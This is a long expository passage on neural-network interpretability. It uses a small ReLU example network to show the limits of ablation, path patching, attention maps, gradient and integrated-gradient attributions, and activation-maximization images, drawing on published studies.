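A direct effect is one that doesn't pass through anything in between. The classic example, which Pearl discusses in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, so the pill prevents some clots by preventing pregnancies. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher has to hold pregnancy fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), a later paper on the same definitions, distinguishes fixing it at one chosen value from fixing it at the value it would have had without the pill.

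The equivalent experiment in a network is to change one component while freezing everything between it and the output. With all three middle units frozen, turning *a* on does not change y. An arrow straight from *a* to y would therefore be wrong if it represented a direct effect, even though *a* affects y through the middle units.

The remaining claim is about a named path, such as *a* to h1 to y. To test it, a researcher changes *a* but lets only h1 receive the change, while h2 and h3 keep the values they had before. Researchers call this path patching, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned it into a general method for stating and testing claims about where in a model a behaviour comes from. Suppose *b* is on and someone turns on *a* as well:

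- through h1, which rises from 1 to 2, y changes by +1
- through h2, which rises from 0 to 1, y changes by −2
- through h3, which stays at 0, y doesn't change

Together these give the total effect of −1. An arrow from *a* to y labelled "lowers" would correctly describe the total effect on this input but not the effect through h1.

### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that removing the name movers did surprisingly little damage, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, kept the behaviour going. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three name movers lowers the score gap of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

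A small addition to the example network shows how this can happen. Add a unit

h4 = ReLU(a + b − h1)

and let y = h1 − 2·h2 + h4. Normally h1 equals a + b, so h4 is 0 on every input and looks dead. Removing h4 changes nothing. Removing h1 also changes nothing, because h4 then becomes a + b and takes its place. Removing both on (1, 0) brings y down from 1 to 0. Someone who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters.

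Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component using only its activations, its gradients and the effect of removing it by itself. They instead measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the primary heads present and with them removed, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. However, researchers must already know which heads are primary to use the method.

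Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, borrow another solution from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it, so simply removing her throw makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, removing her throw leaves the bottle intact, and her throw counts as a cause. In a network, this means pinning later components at their normal values so that they don't change in response to the removal. With h4 pinned at 0, removing h1 on (1, 0) again changes y from 1 to 0.

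In GPT-2 small, simple ablation wrongly scored the backups (0.74) above the name movers (0.14). Pinning corrected the order, with the name movers at 1.16 and the backups at 0.60. But when the team searched for circuits, pinning every eligible component made the results worse on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their tasks but worse on both necessity and sufficiency.

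It is also unclear how many "backups" switch on when something else fails. In the tests for *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 without the name movers, and another went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

Ahmad and colleagues argue that when a later component appears to repair the effect of removing an earlier one, it was usually opposing the earlier one all along. Suppose one component adds 10 to the correct answer's score, and a later component reads that output and subtracts 3. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The later component appears to have restored 3 points, but it only stopped subtracting them.

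To test this, they varied the dose gradually on a true-or-false task in four language models. A component that switches on in an emergency should do nothing until the dose reaches some threshold, whereas standing opposition should change in proportion to the dose. Of 81 later components, 68 responded with a reliable slope, and straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91). This is decent evidence for standing opposition on this task, but it doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere. They tested mainly one task at one token position and acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit too.

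On either account, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Testing components in groups helps, but it can also give unexpected results. In GPT-2 small, removing all 144 heads lowered the score gap by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from removing only the 26 heads in the circuit. The other heads increase the gap when the circuit is present, but shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit is removed.

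Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account of *n* components would require a run for every combination, or 2ⁿ runs. For a single pair of prompts, that is 8 runs for the three middle units and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the attention heads of GPT-2 small.

### States the network never meets

Removing h2 on (1, 1) leaves h1 at 2 and h2 at 0. None of the four inputs produces this combination, and the resulting output, 2, never occurs in the intact network. Does the experiment still reveal anything about how the network normally works?

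Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such states are common. Imagine that a model's natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc even though each coordinate is natural on its own. They also tested three popular intervention methods on real models, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

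Putting a network into a state that no input produces is sometimes harmless. Removing h1 on (1, 0) leaves the middle units at 0, 0 and 1, which is such a state, but it differs from the natural state on (0, 0) only in h3, which doesn't affect y. Grant and colleagues consider deviations harmless to many claims when they don't affect the later computation. The danger is that an unnatural state may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and that this pathway may produce the result the researcher expected.

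To see how, go back to the original network and add a different unit:

h5 = ReLU(h3 − h1), with y = h1 − 2·h2 + h5

This unit is also 0 on all four inputs. Suppose someone who believes that h3 raises y doubles h3 on (1, 0). Then h5 becomes 1 and y rises to 2, which appears to confirm the belief. Doubling h3 did raise y, but through a pathway that plays no part in the network's normal answers.

Madsen and colleagues account for this problem in their definition of faithfulness, which has two parts. Agreement means the explanation predicts the observed effects of interventions to within a set tolerance. Validity means the interventions belong to a family the model was trained to handle. An explanation could predict the effect of doubling h3 within the tolerance, but doubling h3 is not a valid intervention. Their model, Steerling-8B, was trained on text with many words masked out, so masking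 a word gives it a kind of input it was trained on. They count a change to an internal concept as valid if the concept's value stays within the range observed or sampled for it.

For the network with h5, keeping each unit within its own range wouldn't be enough, because the combination of values also matters. Setting h3 to 1 on (0, 0) uses a value that h3 does take, but it activates h5 and raises y to 1.

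A strict validity requirement would also exclude most of the experiments in this section, since nobody trained GPT-2 to work with whole attention heads missing. It seems more sensible to treat validity as a matter of degree. Patching between two similar prompts generally disturbs a model less than setting a component to zero, but it can hide the role of some components. In the names task, swapping the two names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so the test mostly misses the heads that help detect repetition. Replacing the names with three different ones reveals those heads but disturbs the model more.

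### Identical charts, different claims

A picture can show the results of interventions. For example, a bar chart can show how much removing each middle unit lowers y, which is a causal claim that anyone with the network can check.

On the input (0, 1), that chart has bars of height 1, 0 and 0 for h1, h2 and h3. A chart of the units' activations on the same input looks identical, although making it takes one run and no interventions. Viewers can't tell the charts apart from the images alone, so a caption has to state what the researcher changed, what value they gave it, what they held fixed, which inputs they used and how they measured the output.

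## Heatmaps of attention and of input importance

Captions matter especially for heatmaps because very different calculations can produce similar images. Heatmaps colour the words of a text or the pixels of a photograph, and most viewers take the brightest parts to be the reason for the model's answer. An attention map shows how much weight the model gives to each position in a text when it gathers information for one of them. A gradient map shows how sensitive the output is to a very small change in each part of the input.

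### What an attention weight leaves out

An attention head turns a score for each position into a positive weight, so that the weights add up to 1, and outputs the weighted mixture:

weightⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / (exp(score₁) + exp(score₂) + …)

head output = weight₁ × value₁ + weight₂ × value₂ + …

The value is the list of numbers that the head copies from a position. In most language models, the score measures how well another list from that position matches a list from the receiving position.

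An attention map plots a head's attention weights. It is exact in that the head uses these numbers to compute its output. It also supports a limited causal claim. If the weights stay fixed and the value at one position changes, the head's output changes by that position's weight times the change.

Explaining the model's answer from an attention map is much harder, partly because the map omits the values. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two positions whose values are 0.1 and 5. The first position contributes 0.09 and the second contributes 0.5, so the position with the smaller weight contributes more than five times as much. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, cites a correction by Kobayashi and colleagues that accounts for the size of the value vectors.

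The map's column labels can also mislead. Each column is labeled with the word at its position, but after a few layers that position also holds information that earlier heads copied from other words. A large contribution may also have no effect on the answer if later layers cancel it or don't use it, just as the small network's output doesn't depend on h3.

### Is attention an explanation?

Papers on language models often presented attention maps as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

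Most of their models were recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, with an attention layer on top. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they left the word out. They then compared the rankings using a score that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the attention ranking scored about 0.37 against the gradient ranking and 0.30 against the ranking from leaving words out. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, both scores were roughly 0.1.

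The agreement between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65 with a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. This fits the researchers' suspicion about the recurrent models, where the vector at each position already depends on the surrounding words, so a weight on the position of "waste" is not simply a weight on the word itself.

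For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. The model gave one negative film review a score of 0.01, where 1 is positive, and the attention map highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same score. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of 0.006. Across their datasets, they could often make the weights almost as different from the originals as their measure allowed while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. Medical records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them are enough to establish the diagnosis.

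Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The attention layer computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed these parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any single trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention might be one explanation among several, in which case finding another does not refute it.

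They then ran tests of their own on recurrent models:

- **Equal weights.** They forced the attention layer to weight every position equally. On a news dataset, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, barely moved (0.964 to 0.960). On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. A model that doesn't need its attention layer is a poor test of whether attention explains anything.
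- **A trained alternative.** They trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews it matched the original's accuracy, with weights that differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. Such models therefore exist, but their weights are less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace found text by text.
- **Borrowed weights.** They imposed various weights on a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model. The original weights also beat the adversarial ones on two of the other three datasets and tied on the last.

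Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the alternatives should worry anyone who wants one true account of how a model reached its prediction.

The small network outputs 1 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but that does not mean *a* played no part in the first case. Likewise, finding other weights that give the same prediction does not show that the original weights did nothing. The random shuffles are stronger evidence, because if nearly any arrangement of the weights gives the same score, the actual arrangement made little difference on that text. The borrowed weights show that attention carries information about which words matter for the task. This meets only the first of Harding's three criteria, since a second network can rely on information that the first one barely uses.

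The dispute has not been settled theoretically. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides relied mainly on experiments. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that the formal arguments against attention are wrong. Naim and Asher extract the part of the attention weights that affects the output, which they call efficient attention. They report that it is necessary and sufficient for predicting the output in tasks that depend on context. Even if they are right, their result supports a heatmap of the filtered weights, not the raw ones, and the filtering requires knowing what the rest of the model does with the weights. The 2019 experiments also used models with one attention layer, whereas GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers, so information can move between positions many more times before a particular head reads it.

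### Gradients and their relatives

A gradient map colours each pixel or word by its gradient, which is the slope ∂y/∂xᵢ of the output with respect to that input. The map is exact for changes small enough that the slope stays the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several methods that modify the gradient, usually to get a cleaner picture.

Integrated gradients is one of the most popular. It uses a baseline, such as an all-black image, to represent the absence of an input:

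IGᵢ = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × (average of ∂y/∂xᵢ along the straight line from the baseline to x)

These scores sum exactly to the difference between the network's outputs on the input and on the baseline. Guided backpropagation works backwards from the output like an ordinary gradient calculation, but sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU.

On the input (1, 1), these methods give the small network quite different maps:

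| Method | Score for *a* | Score for *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | +1 | +1 |

Turning off either input alone raises y from 0 to 1. Extrapolating from the gradient gives the correct result here, because y equals 2 − a − b in this region. For turning off both inputs, the same method gives y = 2, but y is actually 0 because the slope changes sign when a + b drops below 1.

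Integrated gradients from (0, 0) averages a slope of +1 over the first half of the line and −1 over the second half, which gives each input a score of 0. The scores correctly add up to the total change in y, also 0, but they would suggest to most viewers that neither input matters. Guided backpropagation discards the −2 arriving through h2 because it is negative, and keeps the +1 through h1. It therefore gets the sign wrong, and its map would be the same if the weight on h2 were −20.

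### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues looked for this kind of insensitivity in image classifiers. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output, until no learned weights remained. At each step they compared the new heatmap for a photograph with the original.

Plain gradient maps changed as the network was randomized, and so did the maps of Grad-CAM, a coarser method that uses the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation and from its hybrid with Grad-CAM did not change, however much of the network was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the photograph remains visible in the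 map even when the gradients are random.

A second experiment used networks that had memorised more than 95% of their randomly shuffled training labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape now had nothing to do with its label. An edge detector, which involves no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of these maps.

To read a heatmap causally is to claim that the highlighted pixels matter because of what one particular network does with them. If the heatmap stays the same after someone scrambles the network's weights, it can't be evidence of what the trained network learned, because a viewer would give the same reasons for the output of a network that can't recognise anything.

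Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images might explain the result. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so correct maps for a trained and a random network could both highlight it. They built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each picture contained two objects, and only one of them determined the label. When the objects were an espresso and a baboon and the espresso determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. They still agree that a map has to depend on the model, but they worry that once the tasks are fair, the test is so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

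In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) covered up parts of images in order of importance. Guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output substantially better than gradients or integrated gradients did, even though it fails the scrambling test. They found that noisy maps do well on the test because two random maps are as dissimilar as the usual measure allows. They also argue that maps made before and after scrambling should sometimes be similar. If the early layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever happens in later layers, so an accurate map should leave it dark both before and after those later layers are scrambled.

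This second point can't explain why guided backpropagation's maps still looked the same when every layer was random, though Yona and Greenfeld's point might. The replies rebut the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the network, but not the claim that viewers can't tell when it does. They also show that a map can pass the test and still be useless.

### What the scores can guarantee

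The problem with integrated gradients on (1, 1) is an instance of a general result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP averages the effect of switching an input from its baseline value to its actual value over every order of switching the inputs. With (0, 0) as the baseline, SHAP also gives 0 and 0 for the small network on (1, 1).

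Suppose someone wants to use an input's score to decide between two claims about the model's behaviour near an example, such as "raising this input raises the output" and "raising this input lowers it". The theorem states that for any rule that uses only the scores,

true negative rate ≤ 1 − true positive rate

where each rate is the worst over all the models that fit the claim. A coin toss does as well as this.

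The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the range of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the example with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

The core of the proof is short. Take a model that depends on a single input. Its score must then be

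score = output at the example − average output on the baseline

Changing the model's behaviour far from the example changes the average, and so the score, without changing its behaviour nearby. Any score is therefore compatible with any local behaviour. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they don't use a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change.

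A worst case over all models might not matter for the models people actually train, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance on almost every task. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate input, while people usually read heatmaps by region.

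*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem is unsurprising, because nobody should expect one number per input to describe a complicated function. It gives impossibility results for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and shows that scoring groups of inputs can avoid the problem. The same difficulty appears in the small network, where no single number for *a* can record that *a* raises y when *b* is off and lowers it when *b* is on.

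When inputs carry overlapping information, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that a full ranking of such inputs cannot be both true of each model and stable across the models. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses importance scores to learn about the data, but less serious for someone studying one fixed network.

### Chaining scores across a written answer

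Attention weights and gradients have since become components of larger methods. A language model generates an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a sentence in the prompt can affect the conclusion through the intermediate steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, December 2025) introduced CAGE, a method to account for this indirect influence. Its graphs link pieces of text, unlike the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which link features inside a model.

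CAGE takes an existing method, such as integrated gradients, and scores how much each generated sentence depends on everything before it. It sets negative scores to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and multiplies the scores along each path. Suppose a model writes one intermediate sentence and then its answer. The intermediate sentence draws 0.8 from the first sentence of the prompt and 0.2 from the second. The answer draws 0.1 and 0.3 directly from these sentences, and 0.6 from the intermediate one. The totals are

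first sentence: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58

second sentence: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42

Counting only direct influence would make the second sentence look three times as important as the first.

Walker and Ewetz tested the method on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-text tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. The probability fell faster with chained scores than with direct ones in all 80 main comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on maths problems and 11% on two other datasets.

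They also added irrelevant sentences to the maths problems and checked whether each necessary sentence received a roughly equal share of the credit. Chaining helped in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the best result was only 0.635 out of 1. The target is also debatable, because a model may not rely equally on every sentence it needs.

The deletion test is a real intervention, so it is good evidence that chaining improves the ranking of prompt sentences. It is weaker evidence about the links between generated sentences, which nobody edited. The test also favours two of the five underlying methods, which compute their scores by replacing sentences with the same end-of-text tokens. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) cites a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that measures of this general kind can be unreliable. Because negative scores are dropped, a sentence that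 suppresses a wrong answer would disappear from the graph. Walker and Ewetz defend dropping them on the grounds that chains of negative numbers become unstable, and they describe the graph as an abstraction rather than a picture of the model's internal computation.

### From a heatmap to a causal claim

| Map | Causal claim it supports alone | Experiment that would support more |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | How a change in one position's value would change this head's output, if the weights stayed fixed | Stop the head from reading that position and rerun the model |
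| Gradient | Which way, and how fast, the output responds to a tiny change in one input | Change the input by the amount in question |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP | How much the output would change if the baseline replaced the whole input | Switch inputs to the baseline one at a time and in groups |
| Guided backpropagation | None | Cover the highlighted region and rerun the model |
| Chained scores | None beyond those of the underlying method | Edit an intermediate sentence and let the model write the rest |

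These experiments can require many runs of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels on an X-ray and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. Their simplest method needs about 20,000 runs to test whether a 5% change in the watermark could shift the output by more than 1%, if the test must have no false alarms and at least a 90% chance of detecting such a shift. A heatmap can help researchers choose which pixels to try first.

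## Images and examples of what a unit responds to

A heatmap concerns one input. To find out what a unit responds to in general, researchers look for the inputs that activate it most. They can search a dataset for these inputs (top examples) or build one from scratch (an optimised image).

Suppose the result is an image full of snouts, and someone captions it "snout detector". The caption means that snouts make the unit active, which is a causal claim. Readers often take it to mean also that the unit's activity helps the network recognise animals. Neither method tests this second claim, because both examine only what activates the unit, not how its activity affects the rest of the network. In the small network, h3 is most active when *a* is on and *b* is off. This correctly and completely describes what h3 detects, but h3 has no effect on y.

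### Climbing towards an image

The usual way to build an optimised image is activation maximization, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) defines as a search for the input that gives a chosen unit its highest activation. It works like this:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and record the unit's activation.
3. Calculate the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel.
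4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

As a formula, step 4 is

x ← x + η × ∂activation/∂x

where x is the image and η is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, set out what became the standard recipe, and used 2,560 steps. The target can also be a whole channel, a combination of units or the score for a class. *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to features from an auxiliary model.

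To try this on the small network, treat *a* and *b* as two pixels that can take any value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Starting from a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the slope of h1 is +1 for both pixels, so both get brighter until they reach (1, 1). The slope of h3 is +1 for *a* and −1 for *b*, so the climb ends at (1, 0). The climb for h2 can't start, because its total before ReLU is −0.5. Its output is 0 and stays 0 after a tiny change in either pixel, so there is no slope to follow. From a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, h2 does climb, and ends at (1, 1) like h1. The result can therefore depend on the starting noise. In a large network, the climb may also end on a peak that isn't the highest.

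### What the regularizer adds

Gradient ascent alone produces poor images on a real image network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got images dominated by fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the unit but don't occur in photographs. They don't fully understand why, but part of the cause seems to be that some layers skip or pool positions, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

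The remedy is a regularizer, a penalty for looking unnatural. The search then maximises

activation(x) − λ × R(x)

where R(x) is large for unnatural images and λ sets how much the penalty counts. *SALVE* penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels.

Both penalties can add things to a picture that have nothing to do with the unit, or remove things that do. With a penalty on large pixel values, the search for h1 maximises a + b − λ(a² + b²). When λ = 1, the best image is (0.5, 0.5), a uniform grey that comes entirely from the penalty and makes h1 only half as active as white does. With a penalty on differences between neighbours, the search for h3 maximises h3 − λ|a − b|. For any λ above 1, the best images have *a* equal to *b*, so the penalty has removed the one thing h3 detects, and h3 doesn't respond to them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that, in practice,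 penalties on fine detail also discourage genuine edges.

Another regularizer, used in the 2017 recipe, shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. If a unit does depend on exact positions, its picture won't show it. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a later method, MACO, which holds fixed how much coarse and fine detail the image contains and optimises only how that detail is arranged. The fixed mix of detail comes from photographs.

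The strongest regularizers use a second model that has learned what real images look like. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, until the generated picture strongly activates the target unit. If the picture shows a dog on a lawn, the grass may be there because the unit responds to it or because Stable Diffusion tends to draw dogs outdoors. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert raised this problem in 2017, noting that learned models give the most photorealistic pictures but may make it unclear which parts come from the network under study. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that representing an image as a prompt loses information, and that the loss is worse for units inside the network. It proposes a method, EnergyDPS, to avoid this loss.

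Researchers mostly choose among these options by looking at the results. An essay from the Explainable Intelligent Systems project, also titled *Feature Visualization*, points out that nobody in this field commits to a procedure in advance, and that people tune the procedure by judging the pictures. This favours legible pictures, because a procedure that produces a clean picture of a messy unit looks like an improvement whether or not the picture is more faithful.

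### Causes and correlates

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that building images by optimisation, rather than selecting real ones from a dataset, separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs seldom show a dog's eye without the rest of the face, so an eye detector and a face detector could have the same top examples. Lee (2022) makes the same point in lecture slides, noting that photographs of dogs don't reveal whether a model relies on the ears, the nose or the eyes. Optimisation by gradient ascent favours adding ears around an eye only if the ears also raise the activation.

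The captions in *Feature Visualization* (2017) give three examples from InceptionV1. The top examples for unit 4a:240 are animal faces, but its optimised image suggests snouts. Unit 4a:6 may respond to baseballs or to stripes, and unit 4a:45 may respond to clouds or to fluffiness.

This argument is good but limited. Each optimization step is a small intervention on the input, so apart from what the regularizer adds, whatever builds up in the image does raise the activation, at least in combination with everything else in that image. Top examples involve no intervention. But this advantage shrinks as the regularizer gets stronger. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place all these methods on a scale from unregularized noise to photographs, and note that realistic pictures bring back the risk of misleading correlations.

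"Feature Visualization" notes that an optimised image usually shows only one of the things a unit responds to. The image for unit 4a:143 looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When several images were optimised together and rewarded for differing from each other, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. The unit's top examples broadly agreed, and included a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. However, rewarding differences can also make unrelated objects appear, often eyes.

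Images for random combinations of units often look meaningful too, though less often than images for single units. A meaningful-looking image is therefore weak evidence that its unit is a natural part of the network. Optimisation shows what produces extreme activations, whereas a dataset also lets researchers examine weak and moderate ones.

### Do optimised images and photographs take the same path?

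Even if an optimised image contains real causes of a unit's activity, different causes may activate the unit in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on an unmodified InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used the units of the last layer because each stands for a known class, such as a breed of dog. If an optimised image shows how the network recognises a class, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of that class do.

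They picked ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. For each layer, they measured how similarly two images activate it with a rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) over all the layer's activations. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs of one photograph and one optimised image for the same class. The last of these became a score:

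score = (r_optimised − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Suppose a layer's average correlation is 0.40 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.25 between photographs and optimised images of the same class. The score is (0.25 − 0.20) / (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.25. A score of 1 would mean that an optimised image of a cat resembles a photograph of a cat as much as another cat photograph does, and a score of 0 would mean that it resembles the cat photograph no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

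The score was roughly 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Low scores in the earliest layers would be unremarkable, since a picture can differ from photographs in colour and fine texture and still show the right object. But the low scores continued into layers whose units, according to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues also caution that similar activations in the late layers don't prove that the network processed the two kinds of image in the same way.

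Geirhos and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar images in general would produce this result, using photographs from two other collections, one of which shares no classes with the network's training data. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still activated the network far more similarly than a photograph and an optimised image did. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, though optimised images might be much more unfamiliar than these photographs.

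The scale divides by the gap between same-class and different-class photographs, so it becomes unreliable where that gap is small. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the gap was under 0.01 and smoothed the curve. A more serious limit is that a correlation counts every activation equally, and the network's largest layer has 802,816 of them. A few units that matter could match while the rest differ. The test also compares states without intervening on the intermediate units, so it does not trace causes. It covers only one network, one recipe and last-layer units, while researchers mostly use these images for units further inside.

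An optimised image must pass the test to show how a network handles photographs, but passing is not sufficient. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds to grass. A realistic image of cows on grass would pass easily because it would activate the network as photographs do, yet viewers would wrongly call the unit a cow detector. Top examples pass automatically because they are photographs, and they can mislead in the same way.

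### What the peak of a function leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues prove that we would usually know very little about a unit even if a perfect search, with no regularizer and no artefacts, found the input that activates it most.

We can treat the unit as a function f whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. A viewer learns where f is highest and lowest, and its values at those two points, and then has to predict f at a new input. If the viewer always guesses halfway between the two values, the error is never more than half the difference between them. For most kinds of function, no rule based on this information can guarantee a smaller error.

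The proof needs only two functions of one input. Suppose both have the same minimum, at x = 0, and the same maximum, at x = 1. One function stays at its minimum until x = 0.5 and then climbs to the maximum. The other climbs to the maximum by x = 0.5 and stays there. A viewer who knows only the four facts can't tell the functions apart, so they must make the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5 the functions differ by the whole range, so the prediction is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

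| What the viewer already knows about f | What the four facts allow |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that f is a neural network, even one fitted to data | No guarantee better than guessing halfway |
| f consists of straight pieces, or it never changes direction | No guarantee better than guessing halfway |
| f is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | Errors of a quarter of the range remain possible |
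| f has a known limit on its steepness | If the limit is low enough, telling whether f is nearer its maximum or minimum |
| f is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No guarantee in general |
| f is a multiple of a single input plus a constant | Exact prediction |
| f is constant | Exact prediction |

The fifth row is perhaps the most surprising, since weighted sums are so simple. For any w between 0 and 1, the sum w·a + (1 − w)·(1 − b) is lowest at (0, 1), where it equals 0, and highest at (1, 0), where it equals 1. At (1, 1) it equals w, which could be anything in between.

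The middle units of the small network show the convex case. Both h1 and h2 are lowest at (0, 0), where they are 0, and highest at (1, 1), where h1 is 2 and h2 is 1. Halving h1 and doubling its weight into y makes both peaks 1 without changing the network's output. The four facts (the highest and lowest points and the values there) are then the same for both units. (h2 is also 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a search for the lowest point returns only one.) At (1, 0), the halved h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 0, so any single prediction from these facts is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of the units. At (1, 0.4), the values are 0.7 and 0.4, so a viewer with only these facts couldn't tell whether a unit is nearer the top or the bottom of its range.

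The mix-up would matter a good deal in this network, because one unit raises y and the other lowers it, yet both have the same optimised image, two white pixels.

### Exploration, worst cases and other evidence

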